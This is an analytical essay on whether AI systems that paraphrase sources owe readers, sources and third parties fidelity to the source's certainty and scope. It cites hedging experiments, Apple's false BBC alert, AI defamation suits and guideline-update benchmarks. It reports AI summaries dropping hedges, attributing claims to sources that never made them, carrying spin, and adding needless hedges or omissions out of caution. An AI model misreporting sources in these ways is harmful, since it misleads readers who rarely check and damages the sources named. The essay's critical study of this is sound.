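Few readers of AI summaries open the cited sources. Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links* reports the main figures from a Pew Research Center analysis of 900 American adults' browsing. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on a source cited in it during 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result during 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. Many of these searches probably needed no checking because they were for simple facts, such as the capital of Peru.

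People also rarely check references when their task is to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*. The reference click rate was below 25% for every system and about 12% for ChatGPT, which had the highest engagement. The sample is too small for a precise estimate.

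Surveys give a more favourable picture. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), most of 1,000 American AI users said they verified answers at least some of the time. Many participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) also checked medical answers often, though the interface displayed links and a search tool prominently.

People may overestimate how often they check sources. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions and showed most of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. These participants said they had used the linked sources for 64% to 72% of the questions, but clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have read only the list of links. One wrote that if a link's title agreed with the AI, "then I assumed it was the right answer."

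Even a careful reader may check whether a claim is true rather than whether it matches its source. If she searches the web to find out whether drug D works, she can confirm that other pages recommend it without learning that the trial report used the word "may". To discover that, she has to open the report and find the sentence. Some answers make this difficult by citing no source. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,481 AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, for medical questions. It found no source in 327 of them, and sources were less common for riskier questions.

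The first premise is therefore too strong as a claim about all readers. It is enough for the argument that most readers usually do not open the source.

### How wording changes belief

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), by Kaitlyn Zhou and others, reports the largest differences in reliance. People relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". Few paraphrases change a source's wording as much as these openings differ from one another.

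Kim and colleagues tested more ordinary hedges. Their AI system was designed to be right half the time. Participants who saw no hedges gave the same answer as the system 80.9% of the time. A second group saw "I'm not sure, but" or a similar phrase on half the answers and agreed 74.8% of the time, a significant drop. A third group saw impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems" and agreed 77.6% of the time, which was not significantly lower than with no hedges.

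The impersonal hedge still seems to have lowered agreement with the answers that contained it. Only half the answers in the third group had a hedge, and participants in that group agreed with 70.9% of the hedged answers and 84.7% of the plain ones, a significant difference. So the group's overall result may not count against the second premise, even though a researcher's "may" resembles the impersonal hedge more than "I'm not sure". Participants in this group also agreed with plain answers slightly more often than those who never saw a hedge. That may be chance, but it suggests that if an AI intermediary keeps most of a report's hedges and drops one, readers may take the unhedged claim to be better supported than the rest.

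Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, measured smaller changes of mind. Their 304 participants rated factual claims and opinions on a slider from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI response.

| Wording of the AI response | Average movement towards the AI's position |
|---|---|
| Hedged ("might", "I'm not sure") | 10.6 points |
| Neutral | 15.6 points |
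| Emphatic ("undoubtedly") | 13.2 points |

Neutral wording persuaded people most, and it was the only wording that made them significantly more likely to switch sides than hedged wording did. An AI intermediary changes hedged wording to neutral wording when it turns "may reduce falls" into "reduces falls". Adding "undoubtedly" would distort the source more obviously but, on this evidence, would persuade people less.

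The average shift of five points out of 100 is modest, but the shift was larger among people who were unsure to begin with, as people who ask a chatbot about a drug often are. Both experiments varied the AI system's confidence in its own answers. Neither tested a paraphrase that changed the certainty of a named source, so the second premise depends on an inference from hedges about the system's own answers to hedges about a source's claims.

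Belem and colleagues, in their paper on certainty inflation, make the link more confidently. They write that there is growing evidence that more confident outputs change beliefs more, citing Wu and colleagues and *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026). This slightly overstates the evidence, because Wu and colleagues found that emphatic answers moved people less than neutral ones, and *Belief Offloading* is a conceptual paper with no experiment.

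Guingrich and colleagues describe how an AI system's output could become a lasting belief. A person adopts a belief because of the output, acts on it, and goes on reasoning from it in other situations. If this happens with paraphrases, a patient could still believe that drug D prevents falls long after forgetting where she read it, and would then have no source to check.

Unnecessary hedges also change what people do. In an exploratory analysis of the group with impersonal hedges, Kim and colleagues looked at the questions that the AI system had answered correctly. Participants got 94.8% of these right when the system's answer was plain and 83.1% when it was hedged. The second premise therefore supports a duty against deflation as well as inflation.

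### Inviting people to rely on a statement

The third premise is a moral claim, and everyday examples support it. A tourist who guesses wrong when a stranger asks him for directions is only slightly to blame, but a clerk at a desk marked "Information" is more to blame for the same mistake, because the sign gives people reason to act on what she says.

Similarly, in English law, someone who gives information can owe a duty of care to a person who reasonably relies on it, even without a contract. The House of Lords accepted this principle in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency had asked about a client's finances, and the client's bank replied that the client was good for its ordinary business, but the client later failed.

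Companies that offer AI summaries resemble the clerk more than the tourist. Google places its overviews above the pages they draw on, and chatbot makers advertise that their products can summarise documents. The premise requires only reasonable care, so it does not make a company responsible for every lost nuance. Reasonable care may require very little when summarising a football report, but it requires more when summarising a drug trial.

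The bank in *Hedley Byrne* won because it had given its reference "without responsibility". AI companies likewise print a disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes", near the answer. They could accept all three premises and say they have already warned users.

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether fuller warnings work better than that generic disclaimer. They showed 500 people either the disclaimer or a set of cards explaining the risks of using AI for health information. The cards lowered trust in AI by 0.45 standard deviations but did not make people more confident about when to rely on it. Every group saw some kind of warning, so the experiment cannot show what the disclaimer achieves by itself.

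The warning "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to a perfect paraphrase and a reckless one, so a reader who responds by trusting everything a little less will also discount the faithful sentences. The bank's disclaimer, by contrast, applied to one statement, made to a business that could seek a second opinion. The argument allows a warning in place of fidelity, but it must specify what changed, as in "The report is more cautious than this summary."

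Providing links does not generally excuse an AI system from the duty of fidelity either. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that a model's citation rate did not predict its accuracy. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its responses and was accurate 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 84.7% and was accurate 93.7% of the time.

Users know that a summary is quicker to read than the original, and many accept that it loses something. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only 26% of ChatGPT users in the same Ipsos survey said they would click on at least one media link in a response. On this view, people who choose convenience have no grounds to complain about what the summary loses.

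A user who asks for three sentences chooses brevity and can see that most of the report is missing. She hasn't agreed to claims stronger than the original's, because she can't tell that they were strengthened. Convenience doesn't explain the change either, since a summary that keeps the word "may" takes no longer to read.

When a chatbot writes "the trial found that", it makes a claim about the trial and should be judged on whether that claim is accurate. A company might respond that the summary is a new work, with its own words and emphasis. That defence works for conclusions the chatbot presents as its own. If it writes "I think drug D is worth trying", the question is whether that is good advice. But new wording doesn't excuse misreporting what the trial found. American law also largely protects websites from liability for content that others provide, and a company weakens its claim to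 that protection by insisting that its summaries are new works.

### Readers, sources and third parties

The argument from reliance establishes a duty to readers only. The people who wrote the source do not rely on the paraphrase and may never see it. They still have an interest in it, because others will hold them responsible for its claims.

In December 2024, Apple's iPhone software condensed several BBC News notifications into one alert, which carried the BBC's name and logo and said that Luigi Mangione had shot himself. Mangione, who was accused of murdering the American health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. Another Apple summary, of *New York Times* notifications, said that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been arrested. The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant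 for his arrest.

After the BBC complained, Apple promised to make it clearer when a notification was an AI summary. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, objected that a label would only transfer responsibility to users. After further errors, Apple suspended summaries for news apps in January 2025. It restored them later that year as an option, with a warning that summarising could change a headline's meaning.

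A label would have done more for readers than for the BBC. A reader who sees it can open the app and find the real headline. But people who glance at a locked phone will remember the summary as something the BBC said, and a news organisation depends on being believed. The survey result about trusted sources makes the exchange look worse for publishers, because their names give the AI answer credibility and they risk losing their own when the answer is wrong.

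Third parties are people who are neither readers nor sources. Mangione is one, since he was about to face trial and had an interest in what potential jurors read about him. Another is a patient who has not used an AI system herself but whose doctor reads a summary that exaggerates the results of a clinical trial.

| The duty is owed to | What it protects | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|
| The reader | Her beliefs, and the decisions she bases on them | The reader, for her own use |
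| The source | Its reputation, and its control over what it commits itself to | The source |
| Third parties | The reputation of people the paraphrase mentions, and the safety of people whom the reader treats or advises | Usually nobody, because they do not know about the paraphrase |

The last column matters when a user asks for a looser paraphrase. A student can have a bold version of a paper's argument to practise debating against, but her consent is not enough if she wants to publish it under the researchers' names.

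### Whose words are they?

In *Footing* (1979), the sociologist Erving Goffman divided the role of speaker into the *animator*, who produces the sounds or marks, the *author*, who chooses the words, and the *principal*, whose position the words express. A president who reads out a speech is its animator and principal, but an aide may be its author. A court interpreter speaks the English testimony and chooses its words, but the witness remains its principal.

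In the BBC alert, the iPhone was the animator in Goffman's terms, Apple's model was the author, and the BBC's logo presented the BBC as the principal. The fault lay with the model, which attributed to the BBC a position it did not hold. Goffman's terms also help explain why readers can mistake a chatbot's own advice for the view of the researchers it has just cited. The advice has no obvious principal, so readers may attribute it to the last one named.

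Goffman's author is normally a person who can answer for her choice of words. It is doubtful that a language model can do this, and there is a good case that only people and organisations can owe a duty. Someone who owes a duty can understand the reasons for it, and others can demand an apology or compensation when she breaches it. A model has no money and loses nothing when a court rules against it. Talk of the model's duty could also help a company avoid its own. Air Canada tried something like this in 2024, when it suggested to a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the idea and ordered the airline to pay compensation.

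One argument for a norm on the model's own conduct is that nobody at the company sees a paraphrase before the user does. A duty placed only on companies, such as "take reasonable care", also leaves open what a good paraphrase looks like. A norm such as "do not state a source's claim more firmly than the source does" gives developers something to train for and outsiders something to test.

These positions are compatible. A food regulation can limit the bacteria in milk, and the dairy has the duty to meet that limit. Similarly, a fidelity norm can describe what the AI system should write, while people and companies, rather than the system, have the duty to bring this about.

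The duty divides according to what each party controls. The developer trains the model and can measure how often it inflates claims. The deployer, the company that builds the model into a product, decides which documents the model sees, how much space the summary gets and whose logo appears beside it. Apple was both developer and deployer, but a hospital that buys a model for its patient portal is only a deployer. Users become intermediaries and owe a duty too when they pass a paraphrase on, as a doctor does when she pastes an AI summary into a patient's record.

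### What developers have published

Two leading developers have published norms of conduct for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, tells models not to mislead users, including by deliberately leaving out details that would materially change a user's understanding. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, bars Claude from intentionally creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. It also asks Claude to be calibrated about its own confidence and, when helping a journalist, to handle sourcing and fact-checking as an exemplary journalist would.

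The sentence about journalism comes closest to a fidelity duty, since a good journalist does not turn a source's "may" into "does". The general rules on honesty fit less well. They focus on deliberate deception, and a model that drops a hedge because news stories usually lack one may not be trying to deceive anybody. The word "knowingly" leaves the same gap in the lawyers' rule on candour. The honesty rules on confidence also concern the model's own beliefs, not how sure a source was.

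One passage in the Model Spec could make paraphrases less faithful. It has ranked a confident right answer above a hedged right answer. That is sensible for a question about the world, where an unnecessary hedge wastes the user's time. But if the question is what a cautious trial report says, a confident answer misstates the report, and a model trained on the general ranking might not make this distinction.

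Both documents describe how a company wants its models to behave. Neither gives a misled reader or a misquoted source any remedy.

### Liability for false AI summaries

Courts have begun to decide when a company must pay for a false AI summary, nearly always in cases about reputation. In an early American case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it replied that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The complaint did not mention Walters. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the answer. He was an unusually careful reader, so the ruling is a limited guide to cases involving the general public.

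Later claims have concerned Google. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued in 2025, alleging that an AI Overview falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. The activist Robby Starbuck also sued, alleging that Google's models made false accusations against him. Google tried to have his case thrown out but failed on 24 July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling does not establish that Google is liable.

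*Keene v. Google*, in a federal court in Illinois, raises the question of fidelity most directly. James Keene alleges that an AI Overview described him as serving a life sentence, "according to Wikipedia", when the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. A judge allowed part of the case to proceed in September 2026, and Keene filed an amended complaint in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). He has not yet proved his allegations. If he is right, the overview wronged him and misreported Wikipedia, but only he is suing.

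German courts have gone further, though not uniformly. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court rejected a doctors' association's request for an order against an AI Overview about penis-lengthening surgery. The court accepted that false medical information in an overview could break competition law, but found that this overview, read as a whole, was not false. In June 2026 a Munich court held Google liable for overviews that falsely linked two local publishers to scams. Google is contesting the decision (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). MediaPost expects the ruling to affect other AI platforms too (*Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims*, 2026).

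Liability may make AI systems more accurate, but it may also make them say less. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that they will become cautious and stop naming businesses they might confuse with others. Their answers could then omit small firms that should have been included.

Defamation law is also a poor match for a fidelity duty. In many countries, a company can be liable for repeating a newspaper's false accusation even if its paraphrase is faithful. And a patient who took drug D because a chatbot dropped a "may" has no libel claim, just as a misled newspaper reader has none. She would need another claim, such as negligence or consumer protection. In negligence, she would have to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that the missing "may" led her to take the drug, and that taking it harmed her.

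## When fidelity conflicts with truth, plain language or the reader's question

An AI system can report a source accurately and still mislead the reader. Suppose a woman asks her neighbour whether the bakery is open. He replies, "According to its website, it opens at nine," although he knows the bakery burned down last week. He has reported the website correctly, but she asked about the bakery, so she takes his reply as a reason to walk there.

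Someone who *reports* a claim is committed only to saying that the source made it, while someone who *asserts* it is committed to its truth. The same sentence can be taken either way, depending on the question. If a user asks a chatbot what the 2016 aspirin guideline recommended, a sentence describing the guideline is a report and answers her question. If she asks whether she should take aspirin, she will hear that sentence as advice.

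Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot can assert anything. *Chatting with Bots* treats chatbots as "proto-assertors", whose statements fall short of full assertion. According to *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, most writers on the question, including Butlin and Viebahn (2025), assign responsibility for a chatbot's statements to its owner. The paper argues that a gap in responsibility remains, because speakers owe their commitments to the particular person they are talking to. A fidelity duty can apply before this debate is settled, because the user acts on what she takes the sentence to mean, whoever is committed to it.

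### A source that is wrong or out of date

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel, issues recommendations on preventive care. Its *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease and Colorectal Cancer* (2016) encouraged some people in their fifties to start taking low-dose aspirin. Its *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022) replaced that advice. The table covers people with no history of cardiovascular disease, no raised risk of bleeding and at least a 10% chance of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years.

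| Age | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | Not enough evidence to say | Individual decision |
| 50–59 | Start aspirin | Individual decision |
| 60–69 | Individual decision | Do not start |
| 70 and over | Not enough evidence to say | Do not start |

Suppose a 63-year-old asks a chatbot what the panel recommended in 2016 for people in their fifties. There is a good case for simply telling her. She may want to know whether her doctor acted properly in 2017, and substituting the 2022 advice would make a reasonable prescription look like a mistake. Silent correction also relies on the AI system being more accurate than the source. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) notes that when a model's training conflicts with a text it is given, the model can err by persisting with outdated knowledge or by deferring to a flawed text.

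But many people who ask about an aspirin guideline are deciding whether to take aspirin. In the trials that USPSTF reviewed, low-dose aspirin increased major gastrointestinal bleeding by 58%, and older people bleed more often to begin with. Unlike a court listening to an interpreter, the 63-year-old has nobody to catch an error that the chatbot passes on.

She should therefore be told both what the panel recommended in 2016 and that it has since changed its advice. An answer is indefensible if it leaves out the change and presents the old advice as current or the new advice as if it dated from 2016.

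A system has to incorporate a guideline change into its answer, not just notice it. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models old recommendations along with evidence from the guidelines that replaced them. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of 1,709 cases but fully incorporated it in only 77.9%. The second figure makes the problem look more dangerous than it is, because an answer could fail by omitting a minor detail, and 91.6% of the answers were clinically correct.

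A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, kept outdated content in 10.7% of its answers when a recommendation's strength or certainty had changed, compared with 3.0% when the recommendation was new. Some difference is expected, since a new recommendation often has no older version to keep. Still, the aspirin advice for people in their fifties did change in strength.

Even a current guideline can contain old advice. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 European urology guideline that dropped its recommendations for the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan but kept the history of the drug's use. A system that paraphrased this history in the present tense would wrongly imply that the guideline still recommends the drug.

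### Conclusions stronger than the data

Researchers call a report *spin* when it makes a treatment look better than the data warrant. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trial that compared two breast cancer treatments in 400 women. The main outcome was how long each treatment kept the disease from progressing. The hazard ratio was 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14, so treatment A could have been better or worse than treatment B. The investigators concluded that A was "at least as effective".

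Arguably, an intermediary should pass this conclusion on, because a user who asks what the authors concluded should be told exactly that. A chatbot that substitutes its own conclusion attributes to them something they did not write, and it may also get the statistics wrong. The opposing argument is that the user will probably believe the authors' conclusion, and that an AI system with access to the numbers has no excuse for repeating a claim they do not support.

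AI systems seem more easily swayed by spin than experts are. Yun and colleagues gave 22 models 30 pairs of cancer trial abstracts, one with spin and one that researchers had rewritten without it. On a 0-to-10 scale, the models rated the treatment's benefit 3.38 points higher on average when the abstract had spin. Among the clinicians and cancer researchers in an earlier study, the difference was 0.71. The models also carried the spin into their plain-language summaries, although other models, not patients, judged those summaries. All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier.

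The two versions sometimes differ in content as well as tone. The rewritten abstract of the breast cancer trial adds death rates and omits a secondary result that favoured treatment A, so a reader could reasonably rate that treatment lower. But the experts worked from the same set of abstracts, and the average gap between those who read a version with spin and those who read one without was much smaller.

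Passing on a trial report's verdict and correcting it conflict less than they appear to, because the report contains data as well as its authors' opinion of the data. A chatbot can draw on both and write, "The authors concluded that A was at least as effective as B, but their main comparison found no clear difference." The rewritten abstract's conclusion, that A "was not more effective", would be a poor substitute. It is also too strong, because the confidence interval does not rule out a real advantage.

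### Hedges that express no doubt

Writers also hedge for reasons other than doubt. A hospital that writes "You may wish to call the clinic before stopping this medicine" is politely telling the patient to call. A manufacturer might print "may contain nuts" mainly to avoid a lawsuit. A researcher might write "these results may suggest a possible link" out of habit.

Keeping every such hedge makes a paraphrase harder to read, and a patient who sees "may" in every line cannot tell which one matters. Some readers also think the word is uninformative. In the study of scientific wording by Peters and colleagues, one participant said that a researcher "doesn't need any study at all" to conclude that a treatment might work.

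An AI system usually cannot see why a writer hedged. Even a hedge that a company's lawyer insisted on limits what the company stands behind, however confident its scientists are in private. A paraphrase that drops the hedge attributes to the company a claim it chose not to make.

Asking how the source's intended readers would act on a hedge is more useful than asking why the writer included it. Patients should treat the hospital's sentence as an instruction, so "Call the clinic before you stop" is faithful. The researcher's three hedges can become one, because colleagues would not treat the claim as three times as doubtful. "May contain nuts" has to stay, because someone with an allergy acts on that possibility. If the system cannot tell how readers would act on a hedge, it should keep the hedge.

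### A question that asks for yes or no

A 52-year-old with a 12% risk of cardiovascular disease asks a chatbot, "Should I start taking aspirin? Yes or no?" For people of her age and risk, USPSTF judges the net benefit to be small and leaves the decision to the patient and her doctor. Aspirin would make a non-fatal heart attack somewhat less likely (odds ratio 0.88) but serious bleeding more likely, and a chatbot that answered "yes" or "no" would be making that trade-off for her.

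A reader can fairly complain that "it depends" is useless. People ask for a yes or no because they have to act, and an AI system that answers every medical question with three paragraphs of considerations does not help them decide. Some questions also have a short answer. If a healthy 62-year-old asks whether the USPSTF recommends that he start taking aspirin, "No, it advises against it" is faithful and complete.

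For the 52-year-old, a short answer can name what the decision depends on: "Neither. The panel leaves it to you, and aspirin is more likely to help if your bleeding risk is low and you don't mind a daily pill." The chatbot can also ask first whether the user has already had a heart attack. The recommendation doesn't cover people who have, so a "no" based on it could lead such a user to stop a drug he needs.

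### Sources that disagree

A yes-or-no question is harder still when authorities give opposite answers. *ARCagent* (2026) presents a system that answers clinical questions from guidelines, and uses the example of whether graded exercise therapy is still recommended for ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome). NICE, which issues guidance for England's health service, rejected the therapy in 2021, but an assessment by the German institute IQWiG conflicts with that position. ARCagent cites both. Grok-4.20, without access to the documents, called the therapy an established approach and did not mention any disagreement. ARCagent's developers chose this single example, so it does not show how often their system solves the problem.

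Such disagreement is common. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) cites a review of guidelines on preventing cardiovascular disease, in which only 44 of 124 groups of recommendations were consistent.

One argument for giving a patient a single verdict is that she is less equipped than almost anyone to weigh NICE against IQWiG. If a chatbot gives her two opposing documents, she may pick the one she likes. Presenting both sides can also mislead her when one is outdated or mistaken. But if she gets only a verdict, she won't learn that competent people have looked at the question and disagreed, which she would want to know.

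The chatbot's response should depend on why the sources differ. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four reasons and matches each to a response.

| Why the sources differ | Example | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| They answer different versions of the question | Which airport is biggest, by area or by passengers | Combine the answers |
| Experts or studies disagree | Whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Describe the disagreement neutrally |
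| Some are out of date | How many countries recognise same-sex marriage | Give the latest figure |
| Some are wrong | When a television series came out | Ignore the mistaken source |

Researchers tested models on 458 questions with real search results. When experts or studies disagreed, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode responded appropriately only 36.2% of the time. It often gave only one view or heavily favoured one. When the researchers told it why the sources differed, the figure rose to 87.9%, so the model could describe a disagreement but often failed to identify when it should.

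Newer models still struggle to recognise why sources conflict. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, found that Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the reason correctly in 70.0% of cases on the same set of questions. An AI system with that error rate should be slow to give a verdict that hides a disagreement. If the user wants a verdict anyway, the system can offer its own opinion, say that it is an opinion and name the body that disagrees.

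### When the source's own words mislead

Lay readers do not always get a source's meaning from its wording, so an AI system cannot always avoid these difficulties by staying as close as possible to that wording.

The word "estimated" is a clear example. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) showed people short news reports about official statistics. Some read that British unemployment had fallen by "an estimated 116,000", and others that it had fallen by "116,000". The two groups considered the figure equally certain, although the range around it ran from 17,000 to 215,000. A statistician would know to look for a margin of error after reading "estimated", but most of these readers apparently didn't take it as a warning. In an experiment on migration, "around" also failed to convey uncertainty.

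When the report printed the range, readers noticed the uncertainty but lost little trust. Across four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while a sentence such as "there is some uncertainty around this figure: it could be somewhat higher or lower" lowered it by 0.55. In a test with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, a range made the unemployment rate seem less certain without measurably reducing trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics and found at most a slight loss of trust in the number and none in its source.

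Readers may be right to lose more trust in a number when a sentence, rather than a range, describes its uncertainty, because the sentence sets no limit on the error. Participants also perceived about as much uncertainty when told the figure could be "slightly" higher or lower as when told it could be "a lot" higher or lower. A chatbot that replaces a narrow range with "there is some uncertainty" therefore makes the number look less reliable than the source does, so it should copy the range if there is one. Ranges do not work for everyone, though. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes small focus groups in which a confidence interval on a graph confused women with less education and made them trust the information less.

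Scope is harder to preserve than a margin of error. Peters and colleagues found that lay readers take a sentence such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" to apply more widely than most scientists do. Writers often recommend the past tense as a remedy, since "statins reduced cardiovascular events" describes only what happened in a trial, but laypeople also read past-tense conclusions much more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. One participant also pointed out that "was effective" could mean the treatment had since stopped working.

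Psychologists distinguished between unqualified claims and qualified versions more sharply than laypeople did. They seem to read the unqualified claim as sweeping and to discount it. A defender of close copying could argue that "statins reduce cardiovascular events" is shorthand, and that scientists silently add "in the people studied", but then experts should have rated the two kinds of claim much alike. An AI system that adds "in the people studied" may therefore make the authors seem more careful than they were, instead of spelling out what they meant. It can avoid this by taking the population from the report's methods and stating it as a fact about the study: "The researchers tested statins in people who had already had a heart attack."

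A paraphrase can use plain language without making a sweeping claim. When asked how to report a typical positive result, 64% of the people who expressed a view chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose the unqualified "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified sentence 52% of the time, often because it would be easier for non-experts to understand. DeepSeek's choices were closer to people's.

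### Rendering and comment kept apart

When a source conflicts with the truth, an AI system can report the source's claim first and then comment on it separately, making clear that the comment is its own. Court interpreters separate their own comments from the speaker's words by calling themselves "the interpreter". Similarly, USPSTF keeps its 2016 aspirin recommendation on its website under the notice "This Recommendation is out of date", with a link to the replacement.

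A chatbot could answer the 63-year-old who asked about the 2016 advice like this:

> In 2016, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended that people aged 50 to 59 start taking low-dose aspirin daily if they had at least a 10% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years, had no raised risk of bleeding, had a life expectancy of at least ten years and were willing to take aspirin for that long. I would add, in case you are asking for yourself, that the Task Force replaced this advice in 2022 and now advises people aged 60 or over not to start taking daily aspirin.

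She can check the first paragraph against the 2016 document and the second against the 2022 one. An error in the note would not affect the account of what the panel recommended.

Keeping the paraphrase separate from the chatbot's own notes matters more than which comes first. Still, when old advice could hurt someone, the chatbot should put its warning above the paraphrase, as USPSTF does with its old text. People in a courtroom hear the interpreter out, but someone reading on a phone may stop after one paragraph. The chatbot should add notes only for problems that could change what the reader believes or does, because people would learn to skip them if every paraphrase had one.

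Now suppose there is room for only one sentence:

> The Task Force's 2016 advice to start daily aspirin in your fifties is out of date, and the Task Force now advises against starting at 60 or older.

This keeps the comment but loses the conditions on the old advice, which is acceptable because nobody should still be following that advice. The paraphrase does have to keep the scope of the new advice. The shorter "Over-60s should not take aspirin" would also apply to people who have taken aspirin for years, and USPSTF warns that the benefit of continuing differs from the benefit of starting. It would also apply to people who have had a heart attack, whom the recommendation does not cover. A phone alert could read "US panel: don't start aspirin at 60 or over to prevent a first heart attack or stroke."

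A chatbot can say in a few words that a guideline is out of date, because the reader needs no argument to understand it. Other comments are harder to shorten. If the chatbot writes "According to the report, drug D is safe, but this is probably wrong", the reader has to trust it over the report without being given a reason. When there is no room for the reason, the chatbot should link to a longer answer, and if the source's claim is dangerous, it should leave that claim out of the short answer.

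### Hedges that the source does not contain

A system trained to avoid overstatement may add hedges that aren't in the source. The USPSTF "recommends against" starting aspirin at 60 or older. If a chatbot writes that "some experts suggest aspirin may not be suitable for older adults", it turns a panel's recommendation into a vague opinion, and a 65-year-old may decide to start anyway. "Smoking may be linked to lung cancer" similarly understates a finding that scientists settled decades ago.

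Models do add such hedges. In tests by Cattan and colleagues, the appropriate response when sources agreed was a direct answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode gave one 78.4% of the time. In many of the failures the researchers examined, it expressed uncertainty or offered several answers. Instructing the model to look for the reason behind any conflict raised its success on contested questions from 36.2% to 69.8%, but lowered it from 78.4% to 71.0% where the sources agreed. The drop is about a dozen of 161 questions, so it may be partly chance. Still, a prompt that helps a model find real disagreement may also lead it to imply disagreement where there is none.

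Extra caution can do harm, even when it seems responsible. Kim and colleagues found that people who saw a hedge on a correct medical answer were less likely to get the question right. If an AI system may have misread the source or missed a later version, the doubt is about its own work, not the source, and it should say so: "The Task Force advises against starting aspirin at 60 or over. I have not been able to check whether it has changed this advice since 2022."

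## Methods for preserving epistemic status and checking the result

An instruction to preserve certainty helps, but Belem and colleagues found that models with such an instruction still changed the certainty of about two in five scientific sentences. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested a similar instruction on 1,200 clinical documents. Three models summarised the documents for another clinician and rewrote them in plain language for patients. Depending on the model and the task, they kept the original level of certainty for 34% to 46% of the conditions they mentioned without the instruction, and for 43% to 63% with it. A hospital that needs better results has to change how the system writes or check its output.

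### Quoting before paraphrasing

A system can copy out the passages it will use before it writes in its own words. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, tested this order with GPT-4. The model first answered each question almost entirely in word-for-word quotations from its sources. It then rewrote that answer in looser forms, such as a paraphrase with the same content or a shorter text that could drop details and draw conclusions but not add claims. In these versions, 95% to 100% of the citations supported at least one claim in their sentence. The rate was significantly lower for a system that wrote its answer and then looked for sources.

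Accurate citations did not guarantee that the paraphrase preserved a claim's status. In one published example, the quoted article describes a blood test that people with diabetes get "at least twice a year, or as often as he recommends", where "he" is the doctor. Although GPT-4 had the correct text, its shortened answer told readers to "undergo an A1c test at least twice a year", which turned a description into an instruction and dropped the doctor's discretion.

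The choice of which words to copy therefore matters, as does whether the reader can still see them. For drug D, the decisive words include "may", "adults over 65" and "two small trials" as well as "reduce falls". Raters took over 40% longer to check a paraphrase than to check the quotations behind it, which is a good reason to print the quotation beside the paraphrase. But they found plain lists of quotations the least fluent and least useful answers, so a product might print quotations only beside sentences that a decision depends on.

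### Putting claims into fields

A stricter method is to fill in a record for each claim before paraphrasing it, with one field for the finding and one for each of the five parts of its status. For drug D, "reduces falls" would go in the finding field and "may" in the certainty field. The system would write from this record, and a program could reject any draft that left a field out. The complete record is only a proposal, but researchers have tested parts of it.

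*Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (Tan, D'Souza and Auer, 2026) tested how well five models extract details from 52 scientific papers. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both wrong and missing answers, the models averaged about 65 for single fields, such as the population or the sample size, but about 43 when they had to link several fields correctly, such as each population with its own sample size. A paraphrasing system that made similar linking mistakes could attach one trial's "may" to another trial's result. The extracted records had fields for populations and conditions but none for certainty.

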